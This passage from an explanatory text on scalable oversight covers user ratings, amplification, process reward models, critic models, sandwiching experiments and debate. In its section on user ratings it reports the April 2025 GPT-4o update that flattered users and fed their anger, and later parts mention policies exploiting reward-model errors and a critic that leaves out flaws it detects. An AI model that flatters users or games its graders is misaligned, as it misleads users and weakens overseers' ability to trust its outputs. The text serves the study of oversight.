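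AI feedback has since spread beyond choosing between two answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers went on to use the same labeling models for evaluation and, more recently, to grade answers against rubrics, often written by experts.

### Ratings from ordinary users

User ratings are even cheaper than a model's labels. Users have already read the chatbot's answer, so clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes them a second, and the developer pays nothing. The ratings are also on-policy, meaning they are for the current model's own answers, and they cover the questions people really ask. If users rate one in every thousand of 10 million daily answers, the developer gets 10,000 labels a day.

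But users can only rate what they notice, so their ratings won't reflect errors like the budget figure missing from the report summary. Users may also reward a model for agreeing with them.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

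The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It adds that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, also blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

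This is limited evidence against training on user ratings, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its account, OpenAI also did not compare users with paid raters, who might like agreeable answers too.

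The episode shows more clearly how relying on user reactions to check a model can fail. Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. If people tend to reward flattery, a test based on their approval will miss the sycophancy that training on their approval creates. The update also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

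A few of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had warned that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block future releases over problems with a model's behavior even when the metrics are good.

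## Splitting hard tasks into parts that people can judge

Cheaper raters don't help much when a task is too big for anyone to judge quickly. A ChatGPT user or a labeler with two minutes won't find the doubled budget on page 212 of a 400-page report, and paying someone to read all 400 pages is expensive at almost any wage. Decomposition splits such a task into parts that a person can handle. This lowers h, the hours per judgment, but it can raise N, the number of judgments, so much that total labor increases. Whether it saves labor depends on how many parts a model can take over.

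### The amplification loop

Christiano and colleagues set up amplification as a loop. Suppose the question is whether a project described in a report will stay within its budget.

1. A person asks a smaller question that would help, such as what the project has cost so far, and the current model answers it. After a few of these, the person answers the original question.
2. The human predictor learns to play the person's part from records of these sessions.
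3. The human predictor and the current model answer many more questions together, without the person.
4. The current model learns to give those answers directly, in one step. This is the distillation.

All four processes run at the same time. Hubinger writes M for the model and Amp(M) for the team of a person and the model. Training makes M imitate Amp(M), which improves along with M and stays more capable than it.

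The standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits questions and weighs the answers, not from an outside score. This usually involves value judgments as well as facts. In the budget example, the person decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable. They can do this without reading the whole report, by looking at small parts of it and asking the model about the rest.

### How much labor a tree takes

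Splitting a question, then splitting the parts, and so on produces a tree. If each question has b parts and the splitting goes d levels deep, the number of steps is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

Most of the questions are at the last level, so the total is on the order of bᵈ. With b = 5 and d = 4, there are 625 questions at the bottom and 781 in the whole tree. If people do every step and each takes ten minutes, answering one top-level question takes about 130 hours, and answering a thousand takes about 130,000 hours.

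With distillation, people need to handle only a sample of the steps at each level. Suppose 1,000 examples per level are enough to train the model. People first answer 1,000 of the bottom questions, and the model learns to answer the rest. They then work on 1,000 questions from the level above, using the model's answers to the parts, and continue up to the top. Five levels take 5,000 steps, or about 830 hours, however many questions the model later answers. Without the model, people could answer between six and seven top-level questions in that time.

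The advantage grows with depth. A sixth level would add 3,125 steps to every question that people work through by hand, but only 1,000 steps in total with distillation. (Debate saves labor differently, by having the judge follow a single branch of the tree.)

This assumes that 1,000 examples are enough and that people need to label each level only once. But when the model changes at a lower level, the questions at higher levels come with different answers, and the old labels at those higher levels may no longer fit. Splitting a task therefore doesn't remove the need for on-policy labels.

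### Helping people evaluate

Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to evaluation. The person judges the policy's answer with help from other models, rather than answering the question. To compare two summaries of the report, for example, a labeler might use one helper that finds every budget figure and another that summarizes each chapter. Developers would already have trained these helpers with reward modeling on tasks that were easier to judge. The labeler's choice is then used to train a reward model as usual.

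Each helper needs its own labels, so the method replaces a few very long judgments with a larger number of short ones. In practice, it differs little from amplification. Christiano and colleagues trained their model to imitate the team's answers, but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the team and training the model on that.

### Tests with a simulated person and with real people

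One of the toy problems in the 2018 amplification experiments involved repeatedly shuffling 64 items in the same way. The question of where an item ends up after 40 shuffles can be split into two questions, where it is after 20 and where an item in that position would be after another 20. A short program split each question this way in place of a person, and the model had to learn to answer in one step.

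The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 of these decompositions per problem. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, roughly a thousand times as many. If a person needed one minute for each decomposition, 24,000 would take 400 hours. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more, and said that their experiments do not show whether people can split such tasks at all.

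Ought, a research organization, studied that question with human participants. Its *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who might in turn have 100 copies each. Ought uses "factored cognition" to mean solving problems through many small tasks, done by workers who mostly don't know the overall problem.

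In a 2018 trial, programmers took ten-minute turns on math puzzles, with only the notes and code that earlier participants had left. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of combined work. One of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In the longest chain of turns, 41 people worked on a program with one wrong line that no one fixed. The volunteers had little practice at working this way, though, and many puzzles got only a few turns.

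Ought (2020) then tested whether people could evaluate an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with quotes. In deeper versions, the quotes supported subclaims, which supported the main claim. A second expert added quotes as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

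| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the method worked a little. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments separately for each row, after seeing the data. Three other settings for the deepest trees gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

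The trial saved no labor either. Judges made about 32 judgments per claim on the deepest trees to check a review that one person could read in a few minutes, and the experts had to read it anyway. Ought hoped the method would eventually work on whole collections of books, where reading everything would be impractical.

### Summarizing whole books

Wu and colleagues tested decomposition on a realistic task, summarizing books. A program cut an average book into about 200 sections. The model combined the section summaries in groups of 10 to 13, then combined the results further until one summary remained. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at once, too few for a whole book.

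Doing every step by hand would have taken longer than summarizing the whole book directly. A labeler took about 6.5 minutes to read a section and write a summary, so 200 sections would take about 22 hours, compared with a little over 13 to read the whole book and summarize it. Splitting the book saved time because the model did the lower levels while people worked on a sample of individual steps. Comparing two of the model's summaries was also faster than writing one, at about 1.8 minutes per comparison when labelers made several for the same section. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons. They estimated that, without decomposition, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the same number of hours.

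People didn't need to label every part of the tree. Training started with the opening sections of each book and then added the first summary that combined them. A model trained on only this part of the tree summarized full books about as well as models trained on all of it.

To judge the final summaries, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which must have taken roughly 1,000 hours. On a scale from 1 to 7, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

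Errors also built up from one level to the next. Summaries of full books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Because labelers compared each summary only with the text it summarized, they couldn't catch mistakes the model had made at lower levels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal. Labelers also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so mistakes at lower levels made the labels at higher levels less reliable.

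Wu and colleagues wanted labelers to check the original text when the summaries were confusing, but this would have complicated the labeling, and their models could not read enough text at once. They also left out the last distillation, which would have trained one model to summarize a book directly. Models can now read a whole book at once, which removes one reason for splitting it, but a person still takes 12 hours to read it.

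### Grading reasoning step by step

A model usually solves a math problem in written steps, so its answer is already split into parts. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers at OpenAI had people grade these steps individually. Labelers marked a step as positive if it was correct and reasonable, and could mark ambiguous ones as neutral. The researchers collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 per solution. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final result.

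Step labels show where a solution went wrong. If a labeler marks only the whole solution as wrong, the training algorithm has to infer which of its 11 steps caused the problem. Step labels also expose solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. However, they require more judgments. At an assumed 30 seconds each, 800,000 labels would take almost 6,700 hours.

To save labor, the researchers chose which solutions people saw. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), only about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, labelers saw the most convincing solutions with wrong answers, meaning those that the current process reward model scored highly. But collecting labels was too expensive for the researchers to test at full scale whether these choices helped.

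Later projects have mostly tried to produce step labels automatically. One way is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given point. If eight of ten attempts succeed from just before a step, but only two of ten from just after it, the step is probably a mistake. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses this method for models that write software tests. When the researchers checked 450 of the labels by hand, they corrected 46, or about 10%.

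Another model can also grade the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for a system that searches for information before answering, and the researchers' own labels on 50 of its attempts agreed with the model's 84% of the time. They also compared the labels with a frontier model's, and Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the grader had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. Intermediate reasoning made up only 10% of the steps in this audit, but it is also where there is no final answer or search result to show which grader is right.

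Formal tools can check some steps exactly. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labeled the steps using programs that check logic and proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) used labels from the proof checker Lean to train a model that grades proofs written in ordinary language.

With these methods, people check a few hundred labels instead of producing hundreds of thousands. However, using sampled attempts requires a way to tell whether the final result is right, and proof checkers require statements precise enough to verify, so both work best where human judgment was already easiest to replace. A process reward model is still a learned model, whatever the source of its labels, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit its mistakes, as with any other reward model.

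### Tasks that don't split well

Decomposition assumes that people can judge the parts without knowing the whole. Ought found claims for which this assumption failed. In one review, Ebert called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", and judges had to decide whether they were in high school. He meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered through the review, and no short quote could show it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with novels in which love or resentment builds up through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the book summary built from those chapters.

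Errors are also a bigger problem in larger trees. If each of the 781 steps in the earlier example is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.04%. At 99.9%, the chance is still only 46%. The final answer can still be right despite many of these mistakes, because some don't matter and the person combining the parts may notice a contradiction. But someone who sees only short answers from the steps below has few ways to spot a plausible error. In the 2018 amplification experiments, accuracy dropped slightly with each level of depth, even though the program split every question perfectly.

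Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons to expect that decomposition would work anyway. It doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from the team and the process can repeat. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that people can't do in parallel, and they don't have the office politics that hold back human organizations. Finally, the trained model may learn shortcuts that deal with the problem as a whole instead of copying the tree.

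These are good replies to the complaint that splitting is wasteful, but they don't help if splitting removes what people are supposed to judge. That seems to have happened in a recent experiment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split questions into about nine parts each. People answered the roughly one-fifth of parts that the model was unsure about, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

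On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for reading comprehension, 18 for a very hard academic exam and 10 for factual questions that required searching. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and none of them involved checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

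The gains and the loss in science each come from 30 questions or fewer. The participants were not experts, and a person splitting the questions might have kept track of the main question. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to do so, but they haven't tested this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

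Combining the parts can go wrong even when every part is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses this problem for a high-stakes decision, whether a new AI system is safe. Suppose three tests suggest that it is, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%. If they share a flawed assumption, it could be as high as 10%. The person combining the results has to know how they are related, and can't tell from three short conclusions alone.

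Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate. They argue that recursive reward modeling and debate may both fail for this reason, because neither has a good way to combine related evidence. This seems a more serious objection than inefficiency, since more labor at the bottom of the tree would not fix it.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes a chain instead of a tree. One critic looks for flaws in an answer, a second critic evaluates that critique, and so on. The idea is that each critique is easier to judge than whatever it criticizes, so a person could judge the last one even if the original answer was far too hard to judge. The researchers report that this held in experiments with people, with AI models and with both together. A chain needs far fewer judgments than a tree,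 but the person who judges the last critique has to rely on all the earlier ones.

Leading developers publish little about their training data, so it is hard to tell how much they now use decomposition to train their models. In published research, step-level grading has developed furthest, mostly with automatic labels. Bowkis and colleagues still describe splitting hard-to-check work into easier parts as a candidate method, and the problem of combining the results as unsolved.

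## Model-written critiques as help for human evaluators

A model-written critique is meant to show human evaluators where to look, so that they have much less to read. To help a person judge a summary of a 400-page report, the model reads both and lists possible flaws, for example that the summary leaves out the doubled budget on page 212. The person turns to page 212, checks whether the claim is true, and then judges the summary. The method assumes that checking a claimed error is easier than finding one unaided.

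Critiques could reduce the cost of human judgment by saving time, improving accuracy or reducing the need for expertise. If labelers can check a list of possible errors instead of searching for them, each judgment takes less time. If critiques help labelers catch errors they would have missed, each judgment is more accurate, and the developer may need fewer raters per item. In the earlier example, one rater who is right 90% of the time could replace three who are each right 80% of the time. If the critic supplies knowledge that the labeler lacks, a cheaper generalist can do a specialist's job. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, and most experiments have measured only accuracy.

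### More flaws in about the same time

OpenAI ran the first large test on short texts. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Some labelers worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in their summary.

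Labelers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. The increase could have come from accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the results. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The writers considered 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for labelers working alone, so the extra flaws were mostly real, though many were minor.

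Saunders and colleagues recorded how long labelers took, and assistance barely changed it. Assisted labelers took slightly longer because they had more flaws to write down. But they found 0.96 valid flaws per misleading summary instead of 0.62, so the time per valid flaw fell by roughly a third. The task took people ten minutes at most, so there was little time to save.

Reward models usually learn from choices between outputs, not from lists of flaws. The researchers first tried a task in which labelers compared answers, but found it harder to work with. Still, model-written critiques raised the share of the model's summaries that labelers criticized from 54% to 78%, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A reward model trained on the ratings made with critiques would learn a stricter standard.

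The model's critiques also left out some of what it could detect. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to estimate whether a summary contained any flaw, without naming one. They used this estimate to pick the better of two summaries, then made the same choice using the model's written critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. Using the estimate led to better choices, and its advantage was about as large for big models as for small ones. The critiques did better in tests on addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

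Part of this gap may be harmless, because the estimate could rely on clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tended to be poor. But if a model detects a real error and doesn't describe it, a person working from its list gets no help with that error.

### Training a critic to find bugs

Two years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code based on GPT-4 (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It is hard to reward a critic for finding errors when no one knows where the errors are, so OpenAI paid contractors to create some. A contractor took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and was supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once.

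The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. These rankings were the labels for RLHF. Finally, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked one, using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem raised.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python but sometimes didn't know the library the code used. A critic model that has learned the library can therefore make up for reviewers' missing expertise as well as for details they overlook.

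CriticGPT also raised far more false alarms than people did, including bugs that didn't exist and trivial complaints. When contractors started from its draft, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms. Raters preferred them to unaided human reviews 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided human ones.

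A human review took a median of about 50 minutes, but McAleese and colleagues do not compare the time with and without the critic. They do show how a critic can help choose which answers people review. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. A developer who rechecks only the flagged answers could therefore find about four times as many bad labels per review, although some of the difference may come from showing reviewers the critique.

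One experiment tested critiques on the kind of choice that RLHF uses. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find a suitable pair but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

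Building the critic took a lot of human work too. Judging by the size of the training data, people wrote about 7,300 of the critiques in it. If each took 50 minutes, like the reviews, that would be about 6,000 hours, not counting the rankings. The researchers estimated that matching CriticGPT's bug detection without this extra training would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute. This much human work is worthwhile if the critic then helps with a very large number of judgments, but not for a small project.

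### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether a model can replace expertise. Researchers choose a task that experts can do but that neither non-experts nor the model can do reliably. Non-experts then try to get good answers with the model's help, and experts only assess the results. Cotra called this design *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

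Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat freely with a model that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

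| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or people with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On the exam questions, using the assistant closed a little over half the gap between a single non-expert's score and the estimated score for experts. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic, and to restart the conversation when they suspected an error. Questioning an assistant involves more than reading a list of flaws, but both require people to get true information from an unreliable source.

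The evidence is thin because the results come from four people per task answering 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not. Even so, when their combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was wrong on 19% of exam questions and 12% of story questions.

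The study reports accuracy but not time saved. Conversations on the exam questions averaged about 11 turns, so the model's help probably made each answer slower. On the story questions, each person had five minutes, while reading the story takes 15 to 30. One person with the model saved time but got 77%, well below what people achieve without a time limit. The 86% came from four people, who could use up to 20 minutes between them, about as long as one person needs to read the story.

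*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. The non-expert describes a program in ordinary language, a model builds it, and an expert takes part only in the evaluation. This is a harder case than a multiple-choice exam because the user can't fully specify what they want or reliably check what they get.

### Leaving the easy items to the model

A developer can save much more time by not asking people about most items. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot, Gemini. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. A model with access to a search engine checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that gave the most common verdict.

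The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This also removes 85% of the human work. In the first round, people made about 25 ratings an hour, and each sentence had an average of 5.5 ratings. At that rate, rating every sentence takes about 420 hours, and rating only the 280 uncertain ones takes about 60. In a later round restricted to low-confidence sentences, people made only about 14 ratings an hour, which would raise the 60 hours to about 110. The accuracy gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

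Similar attempts on other tasks have mostly failed to improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues combined people with GPT-5-mini on 1,586 questions, the combination was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports more room for improvement on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI. People and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, were each right a little under two-thirds of the time, but not always on the same questions. Always picking whichever was right would have given 78% accuracy. However, across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best method of choosing between human and model answers averaged 0.3 points below using the better source for every question.

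Confident mistakes are the main danger of this approach. Some questions in that study asked whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. On these, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts often enough to exclude 39 correct human answers. As with AI feedback, people need to check some confident verdicts too.

### Help that makes people agree with the model

When people judge only the difficult items, they see the model's opinion where it is least reliable. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help to see which would still be useful. The most complete version showed search results, quotations from websites, and the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Others left out some of these, and one showed two written arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

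Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved average accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the model's verdict, which people were not shown, was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led people to rely too much on the model.

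The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. By a later round, individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the most complete form of help made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues had earlier reported 91.3% accuracy from combining the model with assisted raters, but that experiment was open to people who had already practiced, which may explain part of the improvement. They also tried paying raters a bonus for accurate work, equal to their hourly rate, but it didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without help.

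They report ratings per hour for each round, but not separately for people with and without help, so the study doesn't show whether quotations made checking faster.

The two later studies also found that people tended to follow the model. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but did not improve significantly on those it got wrong. People were mostly adopting the model's correct suggestions, which a developer could have used without paying human evaluators.

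In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. People who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6% of them, even though the study hid the model's ranking and shuffled the order. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the people who saw Sonnet's answers did better on the questions it got right. The researchers caution that they compared groups of raters and did not establish that the help caused the difference. If it did, the help prevented many of the corrections that justify paying for human evaluation.

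That study did measure time, and on some tasks help made people much slower without consistently making them more accurate. In one example, raters had to guess which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people working alone took between 27 and 80 seconds and got it right. Another three, who worked through smaller questions with the model's answers already filled in, took between 57 and 347 seconds and all got it wrong.

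These experiments gave people answers or evidence, not lists of flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about critics. A critique that points to a specific line of code gives the reader something to check, much like a quotation. If the reader can't check a critique's claim, it is just the model's opinion and could lead them to reject a good answer.

### What false alarms cost

Critics sometimes raise false alarms, which take people time to check and sometimes mislead them. McAleese and colleagues could partly control this with a single setting in their search procedure that changed the length of the critiques. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of labels for each setting.

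Whether false alarms waste much time depends on how long the person would otherwise have searched. Suppose a critic lists 20 possible flaws in the summary of the 400-page report, with page numbers, and each takes five minutes to check. Even if 15 turn out to be false, checking them all takes an hour and 40 minutes, while reading the report could take 12 hours. In a ten-minute task, checking eight suggestions at one minute each would use up most of the time. This may be why Saunders and colleagues saw no time savings. It also suggests that critics could save the most time on long documents and large programs, though CriticGPT's tests used short pieces of code.

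But the person only saves those hours by not reading the rest of the report, and will then miss whatever the critic missed. Reading the whole report along with the critique improves accuracy but takes a little more work than reading the report alone. The assisted labelers in the 2022 experiment could read as much of the passage as they needed and still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. A developer who wants the full saving would therefore need to pay people to read some reports in full, to find out what kinds of errors the critic misses.

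These omissions could matter more once training begins, because the policy can exploit any kind of error that raters and their critic both miss. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases from the labels while introducing new ones. The direct test would train one policy on labels from assisted raters and another on labels from unassisted raters, then compare the code the two policies write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy.

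## Debate as a way to need fewer and shorter judgments

When a critic model claims that a summary is wrong, a person still has to work out whether the critic is right. Debate adds an opposing model with an incentive to respond to the critic. The two models argue until their disagreement is small enough for the judge to check, such as the wording of one footnote. This could lower h, the hours per judgment. It could also lower w, the hourly wage, if the judge no longer has to be an expert.

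### One path through a large tree

Suppose a report adds up 1,024 costs to reach a total. One model defends the total and another disputes it. The defender gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. The challenger then picks the half whose subtotal it disputes. They repeat the process on that half, and after ten rounds a single cost remains. The judge looks up that cost, and the defender wins if the figure it gave is correct.

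At one minute per check, this takes the judge 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours to look up every cost. A list twice as long would take 12 minutes. The method works because a wrong total must have a wrong subtotal below it, so an honest challenger can always pick a half that is wrong. A dishonest challenger ends up at a correct figure. The challenger has to know which half is wrong, though, so the models still do the whole calculation.

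Debate allows a similar saving when a question splits into other questions. In the earlier tree, people needed about 130 hours to do all 781 steps at ten minutes each. A debate follows one branch from top to bottom, which is five steps, or 50 minutes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a less tidy example. A model submits a large change to a program, and a second model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, the second disputes a call to a software library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the live system uses. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

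A debater has to lose whenever its opponent refutes any one of its claims. Otherwise, the judge could not ignore the rest of the debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this rule unintuitive. A judge who is moved by one of a debater's arguments may still want to believe it after the opponent shows that another is misleading.

### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, to work out how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

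Alone, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can handle the class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each further turn of debate can add harder problems. The first model wins on question q if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

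This means the first model has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the second model replies (x₁), the first has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge H accepts the first model's case.

Debate can decide any problem in PSPACE if both models play optimally and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is counting the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. The models halve the range 100 times, much as they halved the list of costs, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether the one remaining number is prime.

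Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. In their much simpler experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time.

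Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. One model writes out every step of a calculation, the other names a step that it disputes, and the judge looks only at that step. For a calculation with s simple logical steps, the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits of information, so a million steps require about 23 bits. Most of these tell the judge which step is in dispute, and only three are for checking it. More generally, the researchers proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

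This strongly supports the idea that judging can stay short while tasks get longer, but bits don't convert directly into minutes of human judging. The judge in the theorem checks one logical operation, while a human judge might have to decide whether a medical trial was flawed.

### Contracts, caffeine and noisy judges

The PSPACE result assumes that both models have unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest model might lose because refuting a lie would take it too long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest model needs only a little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If people always answer the same question the same way, the number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the task.

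"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" gives the example of training a model to write legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training label would be far too expensive. In a doubly-efficient debate, one model writes the contract and justifies each step, a second model may object to a step, and people judge only the disputed step.

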